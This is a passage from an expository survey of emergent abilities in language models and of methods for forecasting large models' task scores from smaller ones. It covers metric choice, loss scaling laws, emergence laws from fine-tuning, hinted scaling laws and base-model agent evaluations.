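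Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts on tasks where they would have scored zero on an ordinary test, and success rates rose steadily with model size. One task was to name a film from a string of emoji, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how well the largest would perform. Their most accurate prediction was that it would solve 5.987% of the problems in a programming test, and it solved 5.990%. Their prediction for the emoji task was about a fifth too high, and in every case the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

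PassUntil needs a task that a model can almost never solve by guessing, which rules out multiple choice. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as *It* from the emoji test because a model could produce such a common word by chance. The method also needs a quick way to check each answer, since hard questions can take tens of thousands of attempts.

### Smooth curves and useful thresholds

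Wei replied to the critics in a blog post (*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, 2023), arguing that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. One could give partial credit for 37, but the amount would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, rates 37 and 98 as equally close to 38 if each digit is a token. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth substitute metric does not explain why the score people care about rises so suddenly.

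Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. It can in the simplest case, where a forecaster who knows p for a future model and the answer length L can calculate the score as p^L. But small errors in p compound with length. For an answer of 100 tokens, a forecast of p = 0.99 gives a score of 37%, but the actual score would be 13% if p turned out to be 0.98 and 61% if it were 0.995. A forecaster could be within one percentage point on p and still be badly wrong about when the model becomes useful.

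Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a sudden rise in score to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone can measure that height, but Barak points out that for many reasoning tasks, people may not know how to break the task into simpler parts on which they can predict progress, especially before they have solved it.

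Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. Wei cites the task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink, and another task where several partial-credit metrics all rise sharply at the same scale. On other tasks, scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. Exact-match scoring can make a rise in p look steeper, but it can't make scores fall while p is rising.

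PassUntil also found a few such cases. On 5 of 8 tasks that tested whether models could pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, success rates accelerated with model size more than the standard formula allows. Hu and colleagues prove that needing to get several steps right can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits overall success. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain. On the remaining 3 tasks, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts on every question, so even this method could not measure the start of the curve.

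### How recent work treats the dispute

Researchers now mostly accept that the choice of metric creates some jumps, but they disagree about the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not all. It points to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the networks' internal representations. According to the survey, it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

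Much of this newer evidence comes from following one model through training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. This is good evidence against the claim that only thresholds produce jumps, but weaker evidence about how a finished model differs from a larger one, which is the comparison that Wei and colleagues plotted and that the emergence criterion requires. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) addressed that comparison in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* and found that models of the same size can split into successes and failures even under continuous measures of loss.

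Checking whether a jump becomes smooth under another metric is now one of several tests for emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible jump. A claim of emergence that holds up under all these checks is stronger than one based on a single curve.

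### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a company's small model gets each token of a ten-token answer right 70% of the time, and its large model does so 98% of the time. Under exact match, the models score 3% and 82%, and an examiner applying the emergence criterion would record a new ability. Under a metric that gives credit for each correct token, they score 70% and 98%, and the same examiner could reasonably say that both models have the ability and the large one is better at it. Under the scheme of Uuk and colleagues, one passed test is enough, so the choice of metric could decide whether the company has legal duties.

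*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of the model, task, metric and prompting strategy together. A law that used emergence as a criterion would have to fix the task, metric and prompting strategy, or companies could choose the combination that suited them. For example, a company could report partial-credit scores to avoid the label, without hiding anything or changing its model.

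A regulator cannot solve the problem by measuring more finely either. With enough attempts per question, even very small models occasionally succeed, so hardly any ability is strictly absent from them. The regulator would have to set a pass mark, which would make the emergence test close to the performance test that Uuk and colleagues listed separately.

Whether partial credit is the fairer choice depends on how the output will be used. A translator can work from a draft with one wrong word in ten, but a program with one wrong token in ten will probably not run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about national comparisons, where the gap between American and Chinese AI could appear to grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one. It advises policymakers to treat the choice of metric as a substantive decision, because any metric implies a view about which improvements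 matter.

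## Extrapolating a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Before paying for a large training run, developers usually train a model ladder, a series of small models that share one recipe and differ in size and amount of training data. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The method works well for pretraining loss and fairly well for an average over many tasks. It often fails for a single task, which is what someone who wants warning of a new ability needs to predict.

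### A law for the loss

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

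Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can trade parameters for data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, including 0.25 from limited data, and Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, including 0.16 from limited data. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%.

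The formula is an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data and disputed their confidence intervals. Still, forecasts of loss tend to be close. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the formula to predict the loss of two larger models to within 0.7%. For one of them, the forecast relied on small models that took 300 times less compute than the larger model.

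### From loss to task score

Gadre and colleagues then added a second formula, which converts loss into an error rate:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b.

Here x is the model's loss on held-out text and y is its error rate, averaged over a set of tasks. The constants a and c are negative, so the error rate is close to b for a very poor model and falls as the loss falls. If a is −1, b is 1 and c is −L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula becomes 1 − p^L, the error rate under the exact-match rule that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed. Gadre and colleagues left all three constants free.

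They fitted the loss law to small models and the second formula to the same models' losses and error rates. They then put the large model's predicted loss into the second formula to forecast its error rate. For each of three collections of training text, they used six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to forecast one with 6.9 billion, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table gives the gap between the forecast and the true error rate, as a percentage of the true rate.

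| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The averages are probably so accurate because forecasts that are too high on some tasks cancel out forecasts that are too low on others. This doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for a single task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, two of the three forecasts missed by about 80%. Even the 0.05% figure rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit.

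Gadre and colleagues had also selected the 17 tasks from an initial 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters could score at least 10 points above chance. This is a reasonable way to test a formula, but it removes every task on which all the models of that size fail, so the good averages are not evidence that the method would predict an emergent ability. The researchers report that adding tasks with scores near chance, such as MMLU, did not invalidate the result, but a task that stays near chance at every size is easy to predict.

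In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) aimed to forecast accuracy on individual tasks. They trained a ladder of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training data for each size. Together, these models used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instead of the general loss, they used a task loss, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to the test questions. They predicted the task loss with a Hoffmann-type formula and converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted that curve to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the ladder models saved during training) and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, in part because the ladder models were too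 small to do well on certain tasks.

On four of eight tasks, including MMLU, they predicted the accuracy of both target models to within 2 percentage points. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where the largest ladder model's results fluctuated between checkpoints, so they could tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

The success on MMLU is surprising, because small models usually score at chance on it. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the format. Normally the model sees all four options and answers with a letter. They instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and took the most probable one as its answer. Small models improve steadily in that format, whereas the ability to answer by letter "does not emerge until the model has several billion parameters". They had only preliminary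 results for the letter format, where accuracy was harder to extrapolate. They therefore accurately forecast how well the models would recognise right answers, but the emergent ability was answering by letter.

### Going straight from compute to score

A forecast in two steps can compound the errors of both. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and relate accuracy directly to training compute C:

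−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula has two constants, so two measurements determine them. If models score 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 20% at 10²¹, it predicts 32% at 10²² and 46% at 10²³.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted this law on twelve benchmarks to models that had used up to 6·10²¹ FLOP, and tested it on models that had used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On LBPP, a hard programming test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13% of the score. When they compared methods on their own models, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7.

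Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse. When they predicted accuracy in a single step, they were off by more than 30 points on average. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues used a different formula and extrapolated over a much shorter distance. Bhagia and colleagues' target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest ladder model, and had more training tokens per parameter than any model on the ladder. Nobody has shown that the direct law would hold over an extrapolation that large.

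The law's accuracy also depends on several conditions. Krajewski and colleagues held training tokens at 20 per parameter, although an extended formula that treats parameters and data separately did nearly as well. They used one training recipe and one mixture of web text, code and maths. When they trained on the web collection C4 alone, the law still fitted general question answering, but scores on code and maths fell to about chance. They tested the models straight after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can make models with similar training compute perform very differently.

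The most restrictive condition is that models must already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. A forecaster therefore has to wait until an ability has begun to show, and can't use the law to predict when that will be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) criticizes most methods in this field on similar grounds, because they need either a family of models at several sizes or scores already well above trivial. A developer with a new architecture may not have either of these.

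### Why a flat start defeats extrapolation

Suppose that the score on some task follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of training compute:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−3·(log₁₀ C − m))).

The number 3 sets the slope, and m sets the midpoint, where the score reaches 50%. Two such tasks might have midpoints at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, midpoint 10²³ | Score, midpoint 10²⁴ |
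|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
| 10²¹ | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10²² | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 95% | 50% |

A developer whose largest test model is trained with 10²¹ FLOP sees scores under 0.3% on two tasks, which a small test would probably record as zero. Yet a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be highly reliable at one task but right only half the time at the other.

Even a test big enough to measure the smaller model's score exactly would not be enough to predict the large model's score. Suppose the score at 10²¹ FLOP is exactly 0.25%. A curve with slope 3 and midpoint 10²³ passes through that point, but so does a curve with slope 2 and midpoint 10²⁴. They again predict 95% and 50% for the large model. To tell them apart, the developer would also need an accurate score at 10²⁰ FLOP, where the first curve gives 0.01% and the second 0.03%, and would have to be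 sure that the true curve is a sigmoid.

A developer can predict a large model's loss from smaller models, but can convert that loss into a task score only if some of the smaller models' scores have started to rise. If all the smaller models score zero, their losses show only that the rise comes at some lower loss.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes a way to raise small models' scores above floor level, reports that an ordinary scaling law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP underestimated a 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score, which was 25.9%, by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP to the fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

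A more flexible formula can describe a sudden rise, but it needs data from the rise itself. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with "breaks", each with its own position, sharpness and change of slope. Among five formulas tested on a set of published results, theirs extrapolated best on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks. They also trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. Performance began to improve steeply at about 415 examples. They would have liked to forecast the rest of the curve using only points from before the break, but they could do so only when the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples.

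*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation on a puzzle where a small network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Each data point is an average of more than 100 training runs. With 100 runs per model, a series of smaller models that normally takes 1% of the target model's training compute would take as much compute as the target.

It is similarly hard to predict whether scores will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, found that a straight line and a curve that levels off fitted the observed scores about equally well. Which of them better predicted later scores varied between training runs and benchmarks.

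### How often task scores follow a law

To find out how common the examples so far are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' results, including those the original analysis had set aside. They checked whether performance plotted against loss followed a straight line after a simple transformation, such as the exponential in the second formula. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%.

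The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, larger models did worse (inverse scaling), and on others performance changed direction as models grew (nonmonotonic scaling). Some tasks improved but with heavy scatter (noisy), and some showed no trend (trendless). In the last group, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, an S-shaped curve described the scores better than a straight line. People usually mean breakthrough scaling when they speak of emergence, but a forecaster who assumes steady improvement will be wrong about the other four groups too.

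Lourie and colleagues obtained the 39% figure by classifying the shapes of curves, not by testing predictions for a held-out model, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. The largest model in the data had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for any of the models and could show a trend at larger sizes.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the shape of a curve can depend on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on the same validation text, but there is no agreed way to choose it. They tried held-out text from C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. With C4 as the validation text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in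 conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training text when they measured loss on C4, but measuring it on code reversed the ranking.

Only the horizontal axis of the graph changed in these comparisons, not the models or their answers. A developer choosing between two sources of training text could end up with either one, depending on the validation text used.

The details of the test matter as well. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a later project by Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained their own models on some of the same text. The two projects differed in model architecture, prompts, task format and sometimes the number of answer options. Three of the ten tasks illustrate the effect:

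- On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the results of Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer options, but followed a clean law in the other project.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the results of Magnusson and colleagues showed no trend, because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. The wider range in the earlier project revealed one.
- On MMLU, both projects found improvement, but the curves differed greatly in shape and in noise.

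The CommonsenseQA case complicates using scaling laws as evidence of what a future model will do. Two competent teams tested similar models on nominally the same benchmark, but only one would have thought the task predictable. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it.

They limit the conclusion to "current practice". They point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, and that training them became routine as people learned how to design and initialise them. Better techniques for measuring and fitting may do the same for scaling laws. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has since made some progress. It argues that no simple formula can fit every shape of curve, and instead trains a neural network to continue a curve from the accuracies so far and the losses on individual tokens. On 66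 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a logistic formula.

### What better tuning repairs

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the unreliability of small experiments to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before a training run. The team fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size and used the best results for the fit.

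| Combinations tried per size | Resulting loss law |
|---|---|
| 4 | not visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | accurate |

Other choices mattered less. Researchers have argued for years over how to count parameters, but the different methods all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate during training made the forecasts much more precise, although a law was recognisable without it.

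Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four attempts, the chance that at least one lands in that range is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. On a poorly tuned ladder, the smallest models' losses are too high by varying amounts, which can obscure the scaling law or distort its shape.

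The remedy takes little compute. If data grows in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so a developer can try hundreds of settings on the smallest models. This suggests that some past small-scale forecasts failed because of flawed technique, a possibility acknowledged in the 2025 paper.

Even with good tuning, a scaling law can be extrapolated only so far. The team fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs each. The laws agreed close to the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, varied widely. A forecast for a model eight times larger than the largest one fitted worked, but small errors grow as forecasts extend further.

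All of this concerns loss, and Lourie and colleagues still describe task scores as hard to predict, citing the 39% figure themselves. They can avoid this problem because their purpose is to choose between model designs. They assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, whatever those abilities are. Predicting loss helps much less with predicting the abilities themselves. In the two-sigmoid example, perfect tuning could let the developer predict the exact loss of the 10²⁴ FLOP model, but if every model on the ladder scored about zero, the developer still couldn't tell whether that loss corresponds to a score of 50% or 95%.

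## Getting a forecast from models that still fail the task

When every model in a series of increasing size scores about zero on a task, a developer can still compare them by measuring how much help each needs to succeed. A model that cannot solve a maths problem may solve it after practising on similar problems, or when given half of the solution. Two models that both score zero may need very different amounts of help, so the amount needed provides a graded measurement even when the scores don't. If a developer can work out how much help has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, it can estimate how well a larger model will do without help.

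Board games offer a precedent. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Jones found in 2021 that changing the board size shifted the curve relating compute to performance but preserved its S-shape. Language benchmarks have no board size to change, so researchers have had to find something else to vary.

### Practice moves the threshold

An early version of the idea uses fine-tuning as the help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case that defeats an ordinary scaling law. Using only models that do no better than chance, they tried to predict when stronger ones would start to succeed. They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss and described its score as

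score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B.

The score stays at the chance level, B, while the loss is above E, then rises in a straight line with slope A once the loss falls below E. A straight line is a crude description of the rise, but Snell and colleagues only wanted to locate the bend at E, the point of emergence. A smoother metric would not have removed the problem, because they saw emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on log-probability.

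Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task moves the bend towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. For D examples, Snell and colleagues fitted

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. They call this an emergence law. To forecast the ordinary few-shot score, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven. In effect, they treated a prompt with five examples as fine-tuning on five examples.

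For each task, the researchers fitted the law using six to nine checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full training set and on random fractions of it, down to 1/16 for MMLU and 1/128 for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The smallest sets often held a few hundred examples. They then checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which do acquire the abilities during training.

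| Task | Predicted loss at emergence | Actual loss at emergence | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, the first model to succeed used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model they needed for the forecast. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, a generous margin equal to the difference in loss between Meta's Llama 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. On CoLA, the ability arrived earlier than forecast, which is worse for someone who wants a warning than if it had arrived later.

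The forecasts depended heavily on which fine-tuning runs were used in the fit. The team had drawn two random samples of examples for each amount of data. The CommonsenseQA forecast was off by 1.56 using only the first sample and by 0.04 using only the second. A forecaster could recognise the larger error, because it puts the threshold either at a loss no model could reach or at one the failing models had already passed. But using only the first sample on MMLU gave an error of 0.24, which is harder to spot, and the method's uncertainty range also missed the true value.

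Snell and colleagues could not check one of their forecasts because it concerned a larger Llama 2 model than any Meta released. The largest released model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that a version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion.

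The researchers also do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Giving the model five examples in the prompt instead of none made no meaningful difference, but even a very restricted update to its weights worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that was already there. In the second case, the small models had some of the ability all along, and a regulator using the four approaches of Uuk and colleagues might notice it through adaptability before any emergence was visible.

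### Showing a model part of the solution

Fine-tuning takes a separate training run for every combination of checkpoint and amount of data. In November 2026 Suze van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University proposed making the test easier instead, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
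- **Masking** shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each word of the answer. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by H, add them to the small model's, and draw the next token from the combined scores.

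For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that a model could not copy it. They also proved that revealing the answer would be useless for forecasting. Suppose a model is given the answer with probability H and otherwise works without a hint. If its unhinted accuracy is a, it scores H + (1 − H)·a. Two models with a = 0 therefore both score H, however close either is to solving the problem. To be useful for forecasting, a hint must help better models more than weaker ones.

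Such hints make a forecast possible. Suppose that, on the task from the earlier example whose score reaches 50% at 10²³ FLOP, a full hint (H = 1) improves the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.01% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 10²¹ | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

A developer with models only up to 10²¹ FLOP sees scores near zero in the first column. However, the 10²⁰ FLOP model with a full hint scores the same as the 10²¹ FLOP model with half a hint, so half a hint has the same effect as ten times the compute, and a full hint the same effect as 100 times. Since the 10²¹ FLOP model scores 50% with a full hint, a model should need 10²³ FLOP to score 50% without one. On the other task in that example, which has its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP, the 10²¹ FLOP model would score only 4.7%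 with a full hint, so the developer can now tell the two tasks apart.

The researchers make this calculation with a single formula for compute and hints together:

L(C, H) = max(F, L₀ + (A − L₀)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

L(C, H) is the predicted accuracy, not a loss. C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. L₀ and A are the lower and upper limits of the scaled sigmoid σ, and the prediction never falls below F. β₁ and β₂ set how strongly accuracy responds to compute and to hints (H), and β₃ shifts the whole curve. In the invented case, β₁ is 3 and β₂ is 6, so one unit of hint has the same effect as raising C by 6/3 = 2, a hundredfold increase in compute or parameters.

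To make a forecast, the researchers fit the six constants (F, L₀, A and the three βs) to the small models' scores at every hint level. They then set H to 0 and C to the large model's value. This assumes that a unit of hint is always worth the same amount of compute. In their measurements, that was nearly true for logit mixing but less so for masking among the weakest models.

### A thousandfold extrapolation

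The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with the same recipe. The models span twelve compute budgets, from 3·10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scores 2% or less on GSM8K, but when shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9·10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%.

Using logit mixing and only the models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, *Hinted Scaling Laws* forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, while the ordinary scaling law missed by 13. The forecast spans a thousandfold increase in compute, but this isn't directly comparable with the fourfold lead of Snell and colleagues, who measured the distance to the first sign of an ability. On Delphi, that first sign comes at around 10²² FLOP, so the comparable lead is about a hundredfold, still much longer than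 theirs.

The researchers repeated the forecast with nine different cutoffs for which small models to include. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest was 6.6, when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. They trained each small model three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. With one seed per compute budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The extra runs take little compute, since three models at 10²⁰ FLOP together use 0.3% of the target's.

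Logit mixing needs a capable teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. For Delphi, the researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and gave it the worked solution. Truncation and masking need no teacher, but a weak model may be unable to use what they reveal. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the entire solution except the answer. Over long extrapolations, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. Their average did well, but the errors may not cancel on another model ladder.

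The team also tested four families of post-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma series. The benchmarks were AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across these families and Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For example, an ordinary law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, and the forecast using hints was off by 3 points. The improvement is partly due to how poorly an ordinary law forecasts from only two scores near zero.

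Two other ways of getting a signal from the small models did less well. The two-step method predicts a loss and then converts it into accuracy. When the researchers fitted both steps to small Delphi models, it predicted a flat line near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding outside models that could already do the task fixed the conversion, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in accuracy. The researchers also tried repeated sampling, treating it as a kind of hint that grew by one unit each time the number of attempts doubled. This generally improved on the ordinary law but was less accurate than combining truncation and masking.

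A hint can also help weaker models more than stronger ones. When the researchers tried logit mixing on Qwen2.5, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. Weaker models make less confident next-word predictions, so the teacher's logits change them more easily. At H = 1, on the steps where the two models disagreed, the teacher's first choice ranked first in the mix 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected the order, but the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

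Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a ladder with a single data recipe, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the method. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without hints, because the right forecast there is trivial. Those cases would reveal false alarms, where the method predicts an ability that doesn't arrive. A regulator relying on hinted forecasts would want to know how often false alarms occur.

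### Starting an agent near the end of a job

Hints work on a test that a model can at least attempt. Many newer benchmarks test agents, models that work through a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. A base model, which has had pretraining but not post-training, often can't write a command in the required format. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real bugs in software projects. Five fixed none, although their post-trained versions score between 38.8% and 80.6%. The sixth fixed 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six.

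Yu and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, get a signal by starting each base model near the end of a job that a stronger model has completed. They replay the stronger model's steps and use the task's own tests to find the decisive step, the first edit after which the software passes. They then measure the base model at that point in three ways:

- **Likelihood:** how much probability it assigns to the text of the successful edit, adjusted for length.
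- **Multiple choice:** how often it picks the successful edit from four options, when the other three failed the tests.
- **Continuation:** how often at least one of several attempts passes the tests when it takes over just before the decisive step. Each attempt can last up to three steps.

They compared these measures for ten base models with the scores of the post-trained versions. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The stronger models' runs came from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark.

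| Measure of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a project) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| HumanEval (writing single functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

For ten models, a correlation of 0.964 is equivalent to three pairs of neighbours swapping places in the ranking. Measuring likelihood over every step of the task, instead of only the decisive one, lowered the correlation to 0.915. The poor result for HumanEval shows that an easier test in the same field is not necessarily a good substitute for the hard one.

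The method forecasts a ranking, not scores, but a ranking is enough for a developer deciding which base model to post-train. The likelihood measure also had a strong linear relationship with the final scores, so forecasting scores may be possible, but Yu and colleagues did not test such a forecast on models left out of the fit. Every post-trained model in the study could do a good part of the task, so the results don't show whether the measures would identify a base model that would fail to learn it.

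Different companies had also post-trained the ten models in different ways, which may have affected the ranking. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical fine-tuning. All three measures ranked these models correctly when the stronger model's runs came from one benchmark, but two of the measures misordered a pair when the runs came from DeepSWE. Yu and colleagues describe their correlations as indicative, and so few models could not support a much stronger claim.

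### Reading along with an expert

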